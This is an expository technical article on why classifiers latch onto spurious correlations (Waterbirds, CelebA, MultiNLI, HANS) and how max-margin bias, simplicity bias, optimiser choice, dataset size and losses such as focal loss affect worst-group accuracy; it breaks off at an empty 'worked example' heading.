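# Loss functions and inductive biases for robustness to spurious correlations

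## What is a spurious correlation, and how is reliance on one measured?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between some property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. A classifier learns from labelled examples and can use anything in them that predicts the label. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels stand on sand, the colour of the ground predicts the animal almost as well as its shape does, and the classifier may mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a medical example, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The detector had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals,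 so it indicated which hospital the X-ray came from and therefore how common pneumonia was there.

Some remedies change the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, while others restrict the model itself. To judge either kind, researchers need a dataset whose misleading cue they know. They most often use Waterbirds, a set of doctored bird photographs.

### The Waterbirds dataset

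Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to test group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the group of examples with the highest loss instead of the average loss. They cut each bird out of its photograph in an existing collection and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts.

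| Group | Training images | A classifier that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | always right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | always right |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, labeling an image "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%), but 0% of the landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. It would look like a decent bird classifier to someone who saw only its average accuracy.

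Some later papers attach these counts to the wrong groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists 3,498 waterbirds on water, and *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) also gives waterbirds on water as 73% of the data. The original paper gives the smallest group as waterbirds on land, with 56 images, which agrees with the table above.

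### Features, environments and groups

The background in Waterbirds is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may relate to it differently in another environment. An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a particular hospital or stretch of coast. The bird is a core feature, a property whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment where the classifier is used. Many papers call core features "invariant" or "stable" and spurious features "shortcuts".

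Statisticians, by contrast, call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon, but neither causes the other. This relationship is stable, and a model could use one to predict the other quite well, so it would not be spurious under the definition above. When Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed to generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or because acting on it would do harm. The definition used here is based on generalisation, so it leaves out correlations that hold everywhere but would be unfair to act on.

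A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group is a group in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. In Waterbirds these are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of P(prediction = label, given group g)

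The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Taking the minimum is useful because it gives a lower bound on accuracy for any test set that contains the same groups in different proportions. Accuracy on such a test set is a weighted average of the group accuracies, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The bound no longer applies if the groups themselves change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the composition of the minority groups, for instance the mix of species in Waterbirds. Most of the existing methods in its comparison then lost worst-group accuracy, and one of them, PDE, lost about 34.7%.

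### How a classifier trains

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

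With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, the model can output a single score f(x) whose sign is its prediction. The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−margin)). It falls as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.31 at 1 and 0.007 at 5, but never reaches zero.

A linear classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the input's features. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example, so it can reach zero training error by memorising even the examples that follow no general pattern. Most modern neural networks are overparameterised on datasets the size of Waterbirds.

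### What worst-group accuracy picks up

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. The trained model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but on new images its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same pattern on other data. Models often had perfect accuracy on training examples from minority groups but did consistently badly on new examples from those groups.

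Measuring accuracy on the worst group requires enough test examples from that group, so the Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, with 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds on each. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The background-only classifier averages 95% with this weighting and 50% without it, so average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable.

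The worst-group accuracy reported for ERM varies between papers. On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8%. Pezeshki and colleagues report 70.4%, or 76.1% when they use group labels on the validation data (examples set aside for choosing training settings). A new method that reaches 80% would therefore improve on ERM by anywhere from 4 to 15 points, depending on which of these results it is compared with.

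A low score can mean that the classifier relies on the background, or that the images in that group are hard. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the background with plain grey at test time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on the usual 95% correlation, and from 38.4% to 94% for one whose training set contained no minority examples. Both networks could recognise the birds, and the backgrounds were causing most of the errors. However, a network trained only on birds against grey, which had no background correlation to learn from that data, scored 75.2% on the ordinary test images, hardly better than the network trained on the correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds may confuse it, or it may have kept some association with water from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection. Either way, a low worst-group accuracy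 shows that the background disturbs the classifier, but a further test is needed to show that the classifier learned the correlation from the training set.

### The other standard datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds: about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The best guess from gender alone is therefore always "not blond", and non-blond women are the largest group. ERM still reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, against 94.8% on average. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the standard error of accuracy on that group can be nearly 4 points, and small differences between methods on CelebA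 are weak evidence that one is better.

Each example in the language dataset MultiNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the hypothesis. Of the training examples with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. ERM's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

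CivilComments contains 448,000 online comments, which a classifier must label as toxic or not toxic. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) describes its 16 groups, each combining a demographic identity with one of the two labels. A classifier may treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

HANS works differently, because it is mainly a test set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it to test whether models trained on MultiNLI rely on three rules of thumb about sentence structure. The broadest rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In the MultiNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. HANS has 10,000 sentence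 pairs for each rule, half that fit it and half that break it. The four models they tested were nearly always right on the pairs that fit and mostly scored below 10% on the pairs that break the rule. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, point out that a model that follows the rules completely scores 50% overall. A score of 50% on HANS can therefore come from total reliance on the rules instead of guessing.

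Waterbirds and CelebA are still in use, although newer datasets exist. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, evaluates on both, with worst-group accuracy as its main measure.

### Fully and partly predictive core features

In Waterbirds, the bird's species determines the label, so the background adds no information about the label once the species is known: P(label | bird, background) = P(label | bird). *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) calls such a core feature fully predictive and puts both Waterbirds and CelebA in this category. The best possible predictor for the training data then ignores the background, and it remains the best predictor in every other environment.

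In other cases, the core feature leaves some uncertainty about the label, and the spurious feature reduces it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the standard example, Colored MNIST, along with a training method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The images are handwritten digits, labelled 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, but each label is then flipped with probability 25%. Each digit is coloured red or green to match its label after this flip, but the colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

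A classifier that reads the digit perfectly is right 75% of the time in all three environments. Colour alone is right 85% of the time over the two training environments together. On a training image, the digit is right and the colour wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.11, and the digit is wrong and the colour right with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21. When the two disagree, colour is therefore right nearly twice as often. The most accurate classifier for the training data follows the colour every time, and in the test environment it is wrong 90% of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reaches the same figure for ERM in a version of the problem with two bits of input. More data of the same kind would not help, since the classifier has correctly learned what best predicts the labels it was given. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in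 High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related trade-off for regression, which implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) argues that core features are fully predictive in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators label the object and ignore its surroundings. The exception it gives is an image in which the object is blurred and the annotator relies on the background. I expect the line between these cases to be less sharp in practice.

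Waterbirds contains enough wrong labels that the 2025 work on hierarchical ambiguity sets also reports results on a corrected version. Even if annotators could identify the bird clearly, a network that recognizes it imperfectly effectively has a core feature that only partly predicts the label.

### Loss and inductive bias

A loss determines the score that a model receives on the training data. An inductive bias is whatever leads a training procedure to one solution among several that fit the data equally well. A small example adapted from Ahuja and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose the bird and the background are each coded as +1 or −1, and a linear classifier adds them with one weight each. Weights of (1, 0) ignore the background, and weights of (1, 0.9) rely on it heavily. Both classify all four groups correctly, because the bird has the larger weight. If the background signal is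 twice as strong in a new environment, the second classifier's margin on a minority example is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so it fails, while the first is unaffected. Counting training errors cannot distinguish these classifiers, so inductive bias determines which one training finds.

A change of loss can work by changing which model scores best. Suppose a model is too small to fit everything and must classify images by either the background or the bird, and that using the bird gives 90% accuracy in every group. Using the background gives higher average accuracy on the Waterbirds training set, at 95%, but only 50% when every group counts equally, so the model that uses the bird then scores best.

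An overparameterised model can fit every group at once, so it does not have to choose between them. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) considers a linear classifier that can separate the training data. It shows that, as the penalty on large parameters shrinks towards zero, cross-entropy leads to the same solution with or without extra weight on minority groups. This solution is the max-margin classifier, the smallest-norm linear classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least one.

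A loss with a different shape can still change the outcome by changing the inductive bias. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes losses that decrease until the margin reaches a threshold and then increase, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the bird example, weights of (1, 0) give every image a margin of 1, while weights of (1, 0.9) give a margin of 1.9 when the background agrees with the bird and 0.1 when it does not. Neither classifier makes training errors, but a loss of this kind with its threshold at 1 favours the one that ignores the background.

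## Why does ordinary training use a spurious feature when a better one is available?

Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so training keeps changing a model's weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Where the weights end up depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts them. The classic optimiser, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers have worked out exactly where this leads for linear classifiers.

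### Gradient descent and the max-margin classifier

Suppose some linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimises the loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. But predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough.

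At large margins, cross-entropy and the steepness of its slope are both close to e^(−margin). Each example therefore moves the weights in the direction that increases its own margin, roughly in proportion to e^(−margin). An example with a margin of 1 has about 2.7 times the effect of one with a margin of 2. Once the weights have grown tenfold in the same direction, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, noticeably affect the weights.

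Because the weights grow without limit, these later pulls also swamp the starting weights. The final direction is therefore a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and by some non-negative coefficient. This is also what characterises the solution of the max-margin problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

After t steps, the training loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance to the max-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so a model with a tiny training loss can still be some way from the max-margin classifier.

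The max-margin classifier is sensitive to the scale of its inputs because the squared norm ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If a feature takes the values +B and −B, a weight of 1/B gives it a margin of 1 and adds 1/B² to the squared norm. A bird feature coded as ±1 therefore adds 1, while a background feature coded as ±10 adds only 0.01, even though the larger scale makes it no more informative.

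Scale alone does not make the max-margin classifier use the background, however. With only these two features, a minority example has a margin of w_bird − B·w_background, which must be at least 1. Any positive weight on the background then requires a larger weight on the bird, so the solution with the smallest weights ignores the background, whatever the value of B. Nagarajan and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the four combinations of bird and background seem to capture everything important about such datasets, yet the max-margin classifier handles them perfectly. Some other property of real data must lead the classifier to use the spurious feature.

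### A linear example with noise

Puli and colleagues use an example with added noise, in which each input is a list of 300 numbers, [B·z, y, δ]. The first number is the spurious feature, where B = 10 and z = ±1, and z agrees with the label y in 90% of training examples. The second is the label itself, a perfect core feature. The other 298, δ, are independent draws from a normal distribution and carry no information about the label.

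A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy but stayed below 40% on test data where the spurious feature z agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it still did worse than guessing on the test data, although its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. The classifier was right on about 90% of new examples where z agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%.

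To see why this solution has a small norm, let d be the number of dimensions and k the number of minority examples, and suppose that d is 100 times k. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, for a squared norm of 1. The alternative has two parts:

- A weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature gives majority examples a margin of +1 and minority examples a margin of −1. It adds 0.01 to the squared norm.
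- The noise weights then have to raise each minority margin by 2. Take the noise vectors of all the minority examples, multiply each by its label, add them up and scale the sum by 2/d. A minority example's own noise is part of this sum, and a noise vector multiplied by itself gives about d, so the example's margin rises by about 2. The noise in a majority example is unrelated to the sum and shifts its margin only by a random amount, typically 2√(k/d) = 0.2. These weights add about 4k/d = 0.04.

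The total is 0.05, a twentieth of the total for using the core feature alone. A slightly larger spurious weight can offset the random shifts in the majority margins, and this adds little to the total because B is large. In effect, the model uses the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise to memorise the rest.

A classifier could also mix the core feature with noise, so the proof has to rule out mixtures with a small norm. Puli and colleagues do this with a lower bound on the norm of any separating classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the spurious one. Ignoring small correction terms, the bound on the squared norm in this example is about 0.07, still above 0.05.

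Their Theorem 1 covers the general case. For n training examples, there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

- n > N₀ and k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), and
- B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier has B·w_z > w_y, meaning that the spurious feature contributes more to the score than the core feature does. On a new minority example the two features together then push towards the wrong label. The memorised noise is no help, because the new example has different noise, so accuracy on such examples is at most 50%.

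The theorem does not strictly apply to the experiment. With the constants used in the proof, 1,000 training examples would require more than 30,000 dimensions even if only one were a minority example, but the experiment has 300 dimensions and about 100 minority examples. The proof shows that the max-margin bias can cause this failure, and the experiment suggests that it is much more common than the proof guarantees. Puli and colleagues also observed the same failure with a penalty on large weights and in neural networks.

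The classifier in the experiment has fewer weights than training examples, so overparameterisation cannot be why it uses the spurious feature. The noise is necessary for this effect, though. Ahuja and colleagues studied a similar linear problem without noise dimensions and concluded that ERM learns only the core feature.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues resolve their puzzle differently, by noting that in real images the core feature is not a single number equal to the label, and some birds are harder to recognise than others. They sorted handwritten digits from MNIST into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and passed the images through a fixed random layer that made the classes linearly separable. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to larger and larger samples, they observed that the norm of the weights kept growing. They suspect this happens because larger samples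 contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they do not try to prove that the norm must grow.

This growth gives the spurious feature a use. Let w_all be the smallest-norm classifier that separates the whole training set using only core features, and w_min the smallest one that separates just the minority examples. The minority is small, so w_min has a much smaller norm. It is therefore cheaper to let the spurious feature classify the majority and use the core features mainly for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. For a spurious feature coded as ±1, and under conditions that include a fully predictive core feature, they prove that the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

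1 − 2√r ≤ w_spurious ≤ 1/r − 1, where r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖

If r is 0.04, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.6. Reversing that feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so any example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the correlation disappears, the minority becomes as large as the majority, r approaches 1, and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

To study this skew, Nagarajan and colleagues used the same digits and added a two-valued feature to represent background colour. They varied how often the colour agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 100%, and tested on images where it always disagreed. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose.

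A second problem, the statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite number of steps. Even on the four-point data, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background, gradient descent first learns to use the background and takes a very long time to unlearn it. All examples have about the same loss at the start, so the first steps follow the average correlation. If the background agrees with the label with probability p, these steps increase the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1.

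Suppose the loss is exponential, e^(−margin), and the bird contributes a to the margin while the background contributes b. Majority examples then have a margin of a + b and minority examples a − b. The majority pulls b up with strength p·e^(−(a+b)), and the minority pulls it down with strength (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b)). These balance at b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 when p is 0.95. Meanwhile a keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. The ratio b/a therefore tends to zero, as the max-margin result requires, but very slowly. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the ratio takes roughly 3,600 units to reach 0.2 and more than 5 million to reach 0.1. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any dataset that meets their conditions and has no geometric skew.

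One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks using a control dataset in which every image appears twice, once with a spurious feature that agrees with the label and once with one that disagrees. The agreeing images were then copied until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced version were still less robust to changes in the strength and correlation of the spurious feature at test time. This held for a fully connected network on digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

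Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the spurious feature need not cause errors, and they give an example of a classifier with such a weight that scores 100% on the test data. This is a fair criticism of the geometric account, which bounds the spurious weight without comparing it with the classifier's reliance on the core feature. Their theorem makes that comparison, but it requires noise dimensions and a spurious feature of large scale. In both accounts, the classifier can have a smaller norm because the spurious feature classifies most of the data correctly.

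### Why larger models can do worse

A model can rely on a spurious feature without being overparameterised, but overparameterisation can make the problem worse. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, giving minority groups extra weight so that every group counted equally in the loss. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group but had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group test accuracies below 40%.

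In one experiment on Waterbirds, a linear classifier was trained on random combinations of features from a fixed network, with extra weight on minority groups. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations, and no model that fitted all the training data exceeded 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with more combinations on both datasets tested. Without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy was poor regardless of the number of combinations.

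A large model, unlike a small one, can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data to find out when this happens. They identified two conditions, and larger models did worse on the minority only when both held:

- The majority groups make up a large share of the data. With a 50% share, the large models had better worst-group accuracy than all the small ones.
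- The spurious feature is informative relative to the core feature. They measured this as the noise variance of the core feature divided by that of the spurious feature, and small models came out ahead only when the ratio was at least 1.

Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. To memorise an example, a classifier has to put weight on that example's noise, so the squared norm of its weights rises with the number of examples memorised. A classifier that uses a clean spurious feature has to memorise only the minority. One that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example whose core feature is misleading, and these make up a fixed fraction of the whole training set. If the minority is small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

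This explanation suggests discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size. A model that relied on the spurious feature would then have to memorise half of the remaining data. On CelebA, discarding examples this way left 3.4% of the training set, and a large network trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points above the best model trained on all the data. By contrast, giving minority examples more weight in a large linear model would not change the max-margin classifier.

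The simulations assume that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, which is questionable for Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label. Sagawa and colleagues also mention the possibility that an accurate rule based on the core feature exists but is too complex for training to favour.

### Simple features first

Many experiments have found that neural networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case from Shah and colleagues (2020). Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 and a car in one class and a 1 and a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation,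 adversarial training and ensembles made no difference.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how this happens in a network with one hidden layer. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the XOR function), so neither predicts the label on its own. The third number is spurious and equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples.

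Early in training, the weights for both features grow exponentially at a similar rate, but the spurious feature has a head start of roughly a factor of √d because it correlates with the label directly. It soon determines nearly all the predictions. Majority examples then have large margins and therefore tiny gradients, so the core feature's growth stalls. Researchers call this kind of effect gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is very small, below about 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no spurious feature.

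A larger minority can change the outcome. The spurious feature stops growing when the large losses on the few minority examples balance the small losses on the many majority examples, and the core feature can then catch up. In an idealised calculation for a single neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority fraction. This rate is 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. Simulations with 100 dimensions also show that the network can eventually learn XOR if λ is large enough, and it then classifies both groups perfectly. It still retains the spurious feature, with some neurons carrying the core feature and others the spurious one.

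Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and does not explain why a better feature isn't learned later. In their example, both features are linear and so equally simple in form, yet training still favors the spurious one. The XOR analysis partly answers the first point by showing how a feature learned early can suppress the other for most of the training run. The second point still holds, and it suggests that simplicity is too narrow an explanation for why training favors a feature.

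In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish between a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They vary availability by increasing a feature's scale or by passing it through random nonlinear layers that the model would have to undo.

In one study, the core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the spurious feature did so no more often. Because the two were correlated, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the spurious feature, so the study measured how much more a trained model relied on it than that classifier did. Neural networks over-relied on the spurious feature when it was sufficiently available, even when it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, the spurious feature indicated the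 right label 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, and the over-reliance increased with the depth of the network.

A similar effect occurred in images where the colour of a square was the core feature and the colour of a circle was the spurious one. Enlarging the circle made a ResNet rely more on the circle's colour. A background fills most of a photograph, so it may also be highly available.

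Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to conflict with the linear example of Puli and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the data. In these experiments, neither feature predicted the label perfectly and there was no noise to memorise, so a linear classifier could not separate the classes. Cross-entropy then has a minimum at finite weights, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight to compensate. Linear models prefer large-scale features when the data are separable and training converges toward the max-margin classifier. Neural networks can prefer them even without these conditions.

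### The choice of optimiser

Gradient descent finds the max-margin classifier described so far, but other optimisers can maximise the margin under a different norm. Adam, the usual choice for neural networks, adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) notes that when every step uses the whole training set, Adam tends towards the classifier whose largest weight is smallest for a given margin. With one example per step, it can instead converge to the same classifier as gradient descent on some datasets.

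The classifier Adam moves towards can also depend on the small constant in its formula that prevents division by zero. In the experiments of *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025), Adam moved towards the ordinary max-margin classifier once the gradients had become small compared with this constant. Results proved for gradient descent are therefore only a guide to networks trained with Adam.

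Muon is a newer optimiser, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Each update to a layer's weight matrix is also a matrix, and it breaks down into separate directions, each with a strength (its singular value). Gradient descent moves furthest in the strongest directions, while Muon sets all the strengths to about 1. If it calculates these directions exactly, Muon maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses this bias.

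Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study how the Muon optimizer affects simplicity bias. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same pace. Earlier work had suggested that this should make Muon better than SGD at avoiding spurious features, because SGD's simplicity bias would lead it to the shortcut.

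Researchers compared two optimizers, SGD and Muon, by training networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position depended on the digit. The pixel was the spurious feature and the digit's shape the core feature. The SGD network relied on shape alone for much of training, while the Muon network began using the pixel earlier. On test images with the pixel removed, SGD reached a higher best accuracy than Muon. When shape and pixel indicated different digits, the final SGD network more often classified the image by shape, and the final Muon network by the pixel.

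When the pixel was made brighter, the result reversed and Muon did better than SGD. SGD learns the stronger pattern first. That is the digit's shape if the pixel is faint, and the pixel if it is bright. Muon learns both at once, which helps when the pixel is bright and hurts when it is faint. Someone asked to name the simpler feature would presumably choose the pixel in both cases, but which feature SGD learns first depends on the strength of the pattern.

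The experiment is small, and its main comparison is between the optimisers at the point in training where each performs best on images without the spurious pixel. Finding that point in practice would require such images. The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that either optimiser is generally safer.

### The amount of data

A preference for simple features can also help or harm depending on the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels from the model's predictions. For N examples its expected length is

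total length = bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label

The first term doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, while the second grows with it. A simple model therefore gives the smaller total on a small dataset, until there is enough data for a more complex model's better predictions to make up for its extra length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and a further 0.7 bits to encode each label, while one based on the shape of a digit takes 1,000 bits and 0.4 bits per label. The shape model gives the shorter total description after 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples. Until then, the preference for simplicity is harmful because it favours colour, and collecting more data fixes this. Now add a third model that recognises the environment from an intricate cue and uses it to improve its predictions, taking 10,000 bits and 0.3 bits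 per label. It overtakes the shape model after 9,000/0.1 = 90,000 examples. Between 3,000 and 90,000 examples, the preference for simplicity protects the core feature, shape, but with more data it favours the third model.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches on a variant of Colored MNIST. The simple spurious feature was colour, and the complex spurious feature was a watermark at the edge of the image, drawn from a set of patterns specific to each environment. They estimated a model's description length from the extra loss it accumulates while learning, so they count a model as simple if it needs few examples to learn. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks' main feature changed.

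The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was more weakly linked to the label, and they switched from shape to watermark later when the set of watermarks was larger. The real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate models uses only one kind of feature.

The second switch happens only when the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, which is common in medical data. For the pneumonia detector, a subtler sign of the hospital than the metal token might become useful only after a great many scans.

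Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, makes complex features easier to use because the network can already extract them. The network should therefore switch earlier from a simple spurious feature to the core feature. By the same reasoning, its later switch to a complex spurious feature could also come sooner.

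## Does a loss that emphasises hard examples help?

Under cross-entropy, examples that a model already classifies well still add to the loss. If there are enough of them, they outweigh the few examples on which the spurious feature fails. One remedy is a loss that shrinks the contribution of well-classified examples, so that training concentrates on hard examples, where the model's current loss is high. Focal loss is the best-known loss of this kind.

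### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced it for systems that find objects in photographs. Their detector examined about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them empty background. Most were easy to classify, but their many small losses could add up to more than the loss from the few locations with objects. Lin and colleagues therefore multiplied cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

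focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and γ sets how strongly the loss down-weights easy examples. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, while an example that the model gets wrong (p below 0.5) keeps at least a quarter. On the standard detection benchmark COCO, this setting raised average precision, the usual score, from 31.1 to 34.0.

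The argument for using focal loss against spurious features is an analogy with object detection. The spurious feature makes majority examples easy, like the empty locations in an image. Minority examples are hard because the spurious feature points to the wrong label, so giving them more weight should weaken the model's reliance on it. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) provides some evidence that minority examples are harder. It ranks examples by the loss of a classifier trained with ERM, and the share of minority examples grows as the selection narrows to the highest losses.

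### A worked example

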